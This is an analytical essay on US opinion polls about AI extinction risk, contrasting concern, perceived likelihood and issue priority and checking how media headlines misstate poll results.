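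The table compares these results with the April 2023 results for extinction. The AI figures in the third row come from two surveys, YouGov's for concern and Rethink Priorities' for likelihood. All figures are percentages except the gap.

| Outcome | Deadline in the likelihood question | Concerned | Call it likely | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, 2025 | 10 years | 65 | 46 | 19 |
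| Extinction from nuclear weapons, 2023 | None | 66 | 70 | −4 |
| Extinction from AI, 2023 | 10 years | 46 | 9 | 37 |
| Extinction from AI, 2023 | None | 46 | 44 | 2 |

The gap between concern and belief isn't unique to AI. For both dangers, concern was much more common than belief when the likelihood question set a 10-year deadline, and about as common when it set none.

The gap at 10 years was about twice as large for AI, but the questions differed too much for that to be very meaningful. A nuclear war would be far less extreme than extinction and so should seem more likely, and Rethink Priorities counted only answers of at least "moderately likely". The nuclear questions also differed from each other, since the country could get into a nuclear war that many Americans never experience personally. That makes it more striking that more people were concerned about the narrower outcome than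 called the broader one likely.

Whether Americans are more concerned about AI or nuclear war depends on the poll. Issues & Insights (2026) reported in February that 62% were concerned about the risk of nuclear conflict involving the United States, Russia or China. That falls between the two 2026 figures for concern about AI, Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45%.

A larger share of Democrats than Republicans were concerned about nuclear war (77% to 58%) and thought one likely (57% to 37%). In both parties, more people were concerned than thought a war likely, by 20 points among Democrats and 21 among Republicans.

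## Whether worry or expectation shows up in priorities and policy views

Issue priority is how highly a person ranks AI among the issues that most concern them or decide their vote. It differs from both worry and perceived likelihood because it is relative. A voter may worry that AI will end humanity and think it fairly likely. If food prices double, that voter may rank AI lower and choose a candidate because of grocery prices, even though their worry about AI and their estimate of the risk have not changed.

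People can answer policy questions without weighing AI against other issues, but their answers depend on what they think of the proposed policy as well as the danger. Someone who expects extinction might oppose a pause because they think it wouldn't work.

### The Argument's poll

Jain's figure of 27% comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their top two issues. According to Jain, exactly a quarter called extinction likely but didn't name AI, and the headline said that they "don't care". The Argument's free summary doesn't give the wording of the likelihood question or say whether it asked about extinction by a certain date. Only paying subscribers can see the full results.

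The 25% follows almost entirely from the other two figures. Because 27% of voters called extinction likely and only 6% named AI, the share who called extinction likely without naming AI had to be between 21% and 27%. If the two answers were unrelated, it would have been about 25%.

The poll shows hardly any connection between expecting extinction and giving AI priority. Roughly 7% of voters who called extinction likely named AI as a priority (about 2% of all voters), compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from 4% to 11%, so a modest link is possible.

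The same figures imply that about two-thirds of the voters who gave AI priority didn't call extinction likely. Many of them presumably had other harms in mind. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quoted a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

### Why so few voters put AI near the top

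Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see AI affecting their own lives. Jain compared it to abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular beforehand, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way. The Argument's poll also found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

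This fits the research on risk and feelings, in which people react more to dangers that are vivid, close and familiar. But the comparison with abortion is limited, because voters could respond to the end of *Roe* after it happened, and nobody could respond to extinction afterward. A smaller disaster or a near miss might make the danger feel real, and the alarming news of September 2026 may have done so for some people.

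The two-issue limit is a simpler explanation for the low figure. A voter who ranks AI third counts the same as one who has never thought about it. If everyone names two issues, the shares add up to 200%. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) similarly asks voters to choose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16, so the average issue gets 12.5%. If three issues got 40% each, the other 13 would average about 6%, the same as AI in The Argument's poll.

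AI looks far more important when people don't have to choose between issues. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workforce, and half said so about promoting innovation. But respondents can call any number of things very important, so the eight in ten probably overstates AI's importance to people as much as the 6% understates it.

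A third possibility is that many people who call extinction likely don't hold the view firmly. The Yahoo/YouGov results suggested that some respondents agree with almost any prediction a pollster offers. Someone who answers that way has no reason to change their priorities.

The two-issue limit explains why few people chose AI, but not why people who called extinction likely chose it about as rarely as everyone else. If a quarter of voters firmly expected AI to kill everyone within their lifetimes, more than 7% of that group should have put AI in their top two. So it seems likely that many of the 27% held the belief loosely or thought extinction was very distant.

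Some may also have seen no way to act on the belief. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few Americans think either major party would handle AI better, and people can't easily choose between parties based on an issue where the two look alike. Pollsters could learn more by asking voters who call extinction likely what percentage chance they give it, when they expect it, and which issues they rank third and fourth.

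In a poll reported by Gizmodo, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other, so its rank may not stay low.

### Rankings of extinction causes

Pollsters sometimes also make people choose between AI and other threats when asking about the most likely causes of human extinction. On 14–16 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens to select up to three causes they thought most likely. According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% robots or AI. AI came fifth of the 11 named causes, just ahead of an extreme volcano or tsunami at 15%.

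The fewer causes people can choose, the smaller AI's share becomes.

| What respondents did | Date | Share for AI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated AI separately as very or somewhat likely to cause extinction | April 2023 | 44 |
| Chose up to three most likely causes | August 2025 | 16 |
| Chose the single most likely cause | April 2023 | 4 |

The first and last figures come from polls that YouGov and Rethink Priorities ran a week apart, so a change in opinion can't explain the difference. The same four causes ranked above AI in both 2023 and 2025.

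People may rank a danger low even if they think it is large. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction this century at 20% from nuclear war, 15% from a pandemic, 12% from climate change and 10% from AI. They would leave AI out of their three choices. Someone else might think that every cause has less than a one-in-a-million chance, but that AI is the most likely, and would choose AI. A pollster would count only the second person as naming AI, although the first thinks extinction from AI is more than 100,000 times as likely.

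The limit doesn't fully explain AI's low share in the 2025 poll, however. The shares for all causes, including "other", add up to 208%, and 10% of people said they didn't know, so the rest chose about 2.3 causes each. At least three in ten respondents therefore left a choice unused, and any of them who left AI out could have added it without dropping another cause. They may have thought it unlikely, or they may have read "most likely" as asking for only one or two causes.

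A ranking can also mislead when comparing groups. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 12% chose AI, while among Republicans, 12% chose climate change and 18% chose AI. A Democrat who has already chosen climate change has fewer choices left for AI. The six-point difference on AI could be chance, but taken at face value it would suggest that Republicans are more troubled by AI. When YouGov asked about concern a year later, liberals expressed much more of it than conservatives.

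### Agreement that extinction should be a priority

In May 2023, many prominent AI researchers and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In its June 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against.

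Agreeing that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, as 59% of adults did, is a much weaker sign of priority than naming AI as a top issue, because people can agree to any number of global priorities. In the same survey, 68% worried little about AI from day to day, so at least 27% must have agreed despite worrying little themselves.

People can also disagree with the statement without thinking extinction unlikely. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new respondents to explain their answers, and David Moss and a colleague sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed by theme. The most common theme was that other priorities mattered more (36%). "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Another 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet, including one who said Siri couldn't reliably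 take dictation. Nearly 9% thought humans would stay in control, and as many mentioned AI's benefits. Some comments fitted more than one theme.

Fewer than a quarter of those who disagreed explicitly rejected the idea of extinction. The true share who rejected it was probably higher, because the count included only what people wrote. Someone who thinks AI can't escape human control, for example, presumably doesn't expect it to kill everyone. The sample was also young and unweighted, and people don't always know the real reasons for their opinions. Even so, many comments objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, or to the urgency, and someone could make either objection and still be concerned.

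This may help explain why adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement in June, even though, in YouGov's poll that April, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity. A majority of the 18-to-24 group still supported the statement. In the follow-up study, 43% of the younger half of those who disagreed mentioned other priorities, often climate change, compared with 28% of the older half. Young people may have been more concerned about AI but less willing to rank it alongside other threats.

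Rethink Priorities warned that people who agreed with the statement might not support particular policies. It also noted that people could support such policies without agreeing that AI is comparable to pandemics or nuclear war.

### Stopping, pausing or slowing down

By September 2026, most Americans wanted companies to develop AI more slowly, but the share who wanted them to stop depended on the alternatives a pollster offered. When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also reported that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

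A Public First poll for *Politico* offered a choice between pausing and continuing AI development. According to The Express Tribune, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. People who wanted slower development had no option that fit, and some probably chose the pause. The phrase "good enough" may also have appealed to people who simply didn't want any more AI.

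A year earlier, a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both.

| Survey | What the pause or stop competed with | Share for a pause or stop |
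|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Nothing; respondents could also support slow development | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Continuing development | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Three other options, including slowing down | 30% |

The highest figure predates the frightening news of September 2026, so growing alarm can't explain the pattern. Many people seem willing to accept a pause but would prefer a slowdown if that were an answer choice.

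Public First and Quinnipiac also asked respondents about the danger itself, so their totals put some limits on how closely policy views can match views of the danger. Only 17% of Public First's respondents were "almost certain" of disaster, so at least 31% backed a pause without being that sure. Another 20% called the risk "significant", which still leaves at least 11% who backed a pause while seeing no more than a moderate risk. But at least 15% saw a moderate risk or worse and didn't choose the pause.

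People can also want rules for AI without being concerned about survival. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 13% of adults supported the standards without that concern. Many may have been thinking of harm to jobs, privacy or children, or may have distrusted the companies. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

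People can reasonably want protection against a disaster they think unlikely, so support for precautions that require little sacrifice should be closer to the share of people who are concerned about extinction than to the share who think it likely. The polls fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if most people wanted regulation for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Questions about regulation in general are ambiguous in the same way. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Half said they were worried about AI, so at least 9% wanted strict rules without being worried. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of the 1,330 adult citizens it surveyed in February and March 2026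 thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, but 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade.

### Which better predicts support for regulation

No American study appears to have compared how well worry about extinction and belief that it is likely predict support for regulating AI. The closest studies treat risk as a single thing. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023, in which people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to support these measures, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to.

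*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in several countries, asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk" to human society. A person could choose the risk end because they expect disaster, feel uneasy, or see few benefits. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to European rules, support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought existing regulation went far enough. Two people equally worried about AI could therefore disagree about new laws because only one thinks current laws are adequate.

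Research on climate change offers better evidence about worry. Smith and Leiserowitz (2013), in *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, surveyed 1,001 American adults in the winter of 2009–10. They asked how strongly people felt each of about ten emotions about global warming, and how much they supported nine policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide. They used a regression to see which feelings, values and personal characteristics were associated with policy support.

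Worry was the strongest predictor of policy support. With everything else held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in worry went with a 0.25-standard-deviation increase in support. Hope (0.16) and interest (0.12) also predicted support, but fear (−0.01) did not. Frightened people may still have cared about policy, because fear and worry were closely correlated (0.67). The result shows only that fear added nothing to the prediction once the researchers had taken worry into account.

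Smith and Leiserowitz also cite a contrast in climate opinion similar to the one in The Argument's poll. In 2011 and 2012, only about a quarter of Americans said global warming should be a top priority for the president and Congress, but around three-quarters supported funding renewable energy research and regulating carbon dioxide. Ranking an issue as a low priority is therefore poor evidence that people oppose action or don't care.

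By contrast, a more recent climate study, *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, found that worry made no significant difference to support for climate policy. People who felt more fearful supported it more, and people who felt more dread supported it less. But the study measured how people felt at that moment, rather than how they felt about the climate, and the emotions and gender together explained only about 5% of the variation in policy support. Fear and dread are also so similar that a regression may not separate them reliably. Still, the result raises the possibility that some of the people most distressed about AI will support less action, perhaps because they feel it is hopeless.

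These findings may not carry over to AI. Smith and Leiserowitz didn't include perceived likelihood among their predictors, so they couldn't show that worry matters more than expectation. Someone who worries about global warming usually believes it is already happening, while someone who worries about extinction from AI may think it will probably never happen. Policy views might also partly cause worry, if people who favour regulation for other reasons say they are worried. Rethink Priorities found that support for AI regulation and for a pause was associated with whether people expected more good or more harm from AI, which suggests that general attitudes play a part.

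Support for a policy may depend more on what people would have to give up than on either worry or expectation. In the climate survey, 85% of people supported funding research into renewable energy, but only 34% supported raising the gasoline tax by 25 cents a gallon. Most AI poll questions about rules don't mention any such sacrifice. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentions only slower development, which many Americans want anyway.

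## Testing published claims that Americans are alarmed

A claim that Americans are alarmed about AI could mean that many people are concerned, that they feel strongly, that they expect a catastrophe by some date, or that they rank AI above other problems. Pollsters use a different question to measure each of these, and writers often treat the answer to one as the answer to another.

### "Terrified" and "fear"

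Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism was headlined "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI". Two days earlier, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, had reported that 63% "fear" AI could end humanity. Both used the poll that Public First ran for *Politico*, in which people rated the risk that AI could destroy humanity. The published answers describe only the size of that risk, so they don't show whether people were afraid.

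A poll would support the word "terrified" only if more than half of people reported strong fear. In the *Politico* poll, 37% called the risk significant or the outcome "almost certain". Even if all of them were terrified, a majority would require at least half of the people who called the risk "moderate" to be terrified too. That is hard to believe, given that 23% of people told YouGov in spring 2026 that advances in AI made them feel scared.

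Landymore also wrote that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". According to The Express Tribune, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. This doesn't show that respondents agreed with the warnings, because people can think an executive is sincere but mistaken.

The terror that Americans are said to feel "now" may not be new. Meyer (2023), in *Most Americans see A.I. as an existential threat*, had already called most Americans "pretty terrified" after a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% thought AI could threaten humanity and 22% disagreed. The *Politico* figures three years later were 63% and 22%. The questions differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it is no evidence of a sudden change.

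Common Dreams' headline is easier to defend because someone can "fear" that it will rain without being frightened. In that weaker sense, most people who see at least a moderate risk probably do fear that AI could end humanity. But many readers will take the word to mean an emotion, which the reported answers don't measure.

International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) also used the verb "fear" to describe Quinnipiac's 73%. That headline has a better basis, since Quinnipiac asked about concern, but nearly half of the 73% were only "somewhat concerned". Quinnipiac's own headline used "concerned". Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist quoted in the release, mentioned "fear of harm", but not specifically fear of extinction.

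### "Believe AI will destroy humanity"

In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity at some point, including 20% who thought it very likely. The question had no deadline, and most of the 53% chose only "somewhat likely". The result doesn't show that "53% of Americans believe AI will destroy humanity", because people who believe that something will happen presumably think it more likely than not.

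Writers can make the opposite mistake with the same kind of question. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote that opinion research "confirms" that the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. That fits Rethink Priorities' results for extinction within 10 or 50 years, but not the Yahoo/YouGov result from the month before their paper. They should have stated the time period their claim covers.

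### 80,000 Hours and the 46%

80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* is about YouGov's nine-cause poll of April 2023. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives careers advice and considers extinction risks among the world's most pressing problems. Of the claims that Americans are alarmed, this article's claim fits its poll best. The headline is about how many people are concerned, which is what YouGov measured, and the article includes the caveat "if we take the results at face value".

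The article made one error when it described the 46% as "concerned" or "very concerned". The weaker of the two YouGov answers counted was "somewhat concerned", and most of the 46% chose it.

80,000 Hours suggested that people who warn about AI might now need to worry less about sounding like science fiction. The best support for this is that only 10% of YouGov's respondents called extinction by AI impossible. But a quarter of the same respondents were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and 37% about an asteroid. The article called some of the public's concerns "off base" and cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an asteroid has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If people also say they are concerned about aliens, their concern about AI doesn't show that they have stopped thinking of extinction by AI as science fiction.

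The article also said that AI was "quickly becoming a common concern". A single poll can't show a trend, and by the end of 2024 YouGov's figure had fallen to 36%.

### "Americans really don't care about AI yet"

By contrast, the political scientist Andy Hall, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), pointed out that AI was only the 29th most important issue to Americans and concluded that, outside the technology industry, people "really don't care about AI yet".

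Hall wasn't surprised that people give negative answers about AI, since they have been negative about technology for years. Americans have disliked social media for a decade, and there have been protests and a shooting at YouTube's headquarters, but Hall saw no meaningful political action as a result. Hall expected a real backlash against AI only once unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people blamed AI.

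Hall was writing about AI in general, but the argument is at least as strong for extinction. People who truly thought AI might kill their children would surely act on it, for example by questioning candidates or changing their vote. If hardly anyone does, the answers people give pollsters may not reflect beliefs that guide their behavior.

However, Hall's figure doesn't show that Americans "don't care" about AI, because it measures priority rather than concern. Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find* gives the same rank, 29th out of 39 issues, and reports that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. Few people would say that Americans don't care about abortion. The ranking supports the narrower claim that most voters consider other issues more important than AI.

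Priority also depends on how many issues people can name. When Gallup asks for the most important problem facing the country, fewer than 0.5% of people give an answer in the category that includes AI, according to *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay by a supporter of slowing AI down. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues. In October 2026, 35% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Some of the increase may reflect a real change in opinion, because the polls come from different dates. Even in the AP-NORC poll, AI was well behind the economy (85%) and health care (69%).

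Jain's headline that a quarter of voters think AI could end humanity "and don't care" has the same problem as Hall's claim. The summary beneath it says these voters don't rank AI as an important issue, but the poll shows only that they left it out of their top two issues. The summary also says that "almost no one seems too concerned", although 45% of adults had told YouGov two months earlier that they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

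Axios' *Poll* (2023) was more careful. It reported that regulating AI was "not a priority for Americans", and this claim matches what the poll measured. Immigration, gun reform, health care, the Israel–Hamas war and government shutdowns all ranked above AI regulation. Axios also suggested that Congress might put off decisions until after the 2024 election, which is a reasonable inference because politicians have less reason to hurry when voters care more about other things.

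The table compares six of these claims with the polls behind them.

| Claim | What the claim needs | What the polls measured | Wording the data support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Americans are "terrified" of AI | Intensity of concern | Size of the risk | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity; 17% call it "almost certain" |
| 63% "fear" AI could end humanity | Breadth of concern | Size of the risk | The same as above |
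| 53% believe AI will destroy humanity | Expectation, ideally by a date | Likelihood, with no deadline | 53% call it at least somewhat likely at some point; 20% call it very likely |
| The public is more concerned about extinction from AI than expected | Breadth of concern | Breadth of concern | 46% are concerned; 18% are very concerned |
| Americans "really don't care about AI yet" | Breadth of concern | Priority | AI ranks 29th out of 39 issues |
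| The public considers catastrophe from AI unlikely | Expectation by a date | Likelihood, with various deadlines or none | 22% call extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely |

### Whether messages about extinction move people

Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand action on AI, and they accept that extinction is a real risk. But they argue that talking about extinction is a poor way to win support. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

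A survey on 20–21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

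This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if they saw them one at a time. But its scores are relative, so some of the 18 messages would have come last whether they had all persuaded everyone to sign a petition or none had persuaded anyone. People found messages about jobs more compelling than messages about extinction, but this doesn't show that messages about extinction have no effect. The test also didn't measure whether anyone took action.

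Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. One unpopular message about AI as a therapist pulled down the average for mental health, and one badly chosen message might have done the same for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues do report that theme mattered more than style. But they overstate the result in their summary by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", when it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

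The paper also notes that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite several famous warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to AI. This is better evidence about behaviour, although searching for a topic is very different from campaigning on it. The focus groups complicate the paper's case for talking about jobs instead of extinction, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to jobs with political action.

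A more direct test would be to show each person one randomly chosen message and then offer them a real petition to sign. Even if the extinction message gained the fewest signatures, that wouldn't show that people were unconcerned about extinction, because they might already be concerned and see no point in signing.

### Which number should matter for policy

Advocates of regulation can accept that most people think extinction is unlikely and still argue that concern is a good basis for policy. One supporter of a pause, quoted by Common Dreams, said that "even a 5% chance" of disasters such as the release of a bioweapon was too great a risk. On this view, the share of people who call extinction likely is the wrong number to use. But this argument, like the expected-loss argument, depends on the chance being about 5%, and opinion polls can't establish that.

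Public concern matters because people in a democracy should have some say in how much danger others expose them to. Concern is more relevant here than how likely people think extinction is, because it also reflects how bad they think extinction would be. Questions about specific policies are even more relevant, especially if they mention what people would have to give up.

People give up nothing by saying they are concerned, which is a good reason not to treat the 73% as a mandate for a costly policy. But they also give up nothing by calling extinction likely or unlikely, so this is no reason to prefer a likelihood question. A ranking question at least makes people choose between issues, although answering it requires no sacrifice either.

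*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* accepts that AI is a low priority for voters but argues that their dislike of it can still slow dangerous development. Whistleblowers and journalists find it easier to act when they expect support, and companies try to appease the public. The essay also argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than starting them, citing the failed attempt to repeal Obamacare. If so, widespread but mild concern could matter without deciding an election.

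Opposition to data centres gives this claim some support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and EconoTimes reports a Gallup survey in which 30% of registered voters rated data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. However, people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills. The essay advises campaigners to emphasise job loss and surveillance with most audiences, because those fears are more visceral than fear of extinction.

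Hall agrees with the essay that people dislike AI and that few make it a priority, but disagrees about whether that dislike can affect policy while AI remains a low priority. Survey questions about concern or likelihood can't settle this. The best evidence would be how legislators and companies act when the public is hostile to AI but voters are focused on other issues.

### A rule for reporting

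Dreksler and colleagues warn that the results of surveys about AI depend heavily on how pollsters frame the questions, whom they sample and when. Most of the misleading claims above would have been harder to make if the writers had accompanied every combined figure with the question's wording, its deadline or lack of one, its answer scale, and the share who chose "very" or the strongest equivalent.

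A report of Quinnipiac's poll that follows the rule could read: "73% of adults were concerned about the possibility that future AI systems 'could potentially threaten human survival', including 38% who were very concerned. The question gave no deadline, and the other choices were 'not so concerned' and 'not concerned at all'." A shorter version for a headline could be "73% concerned AI could threaten human survival, 38% very concerned".
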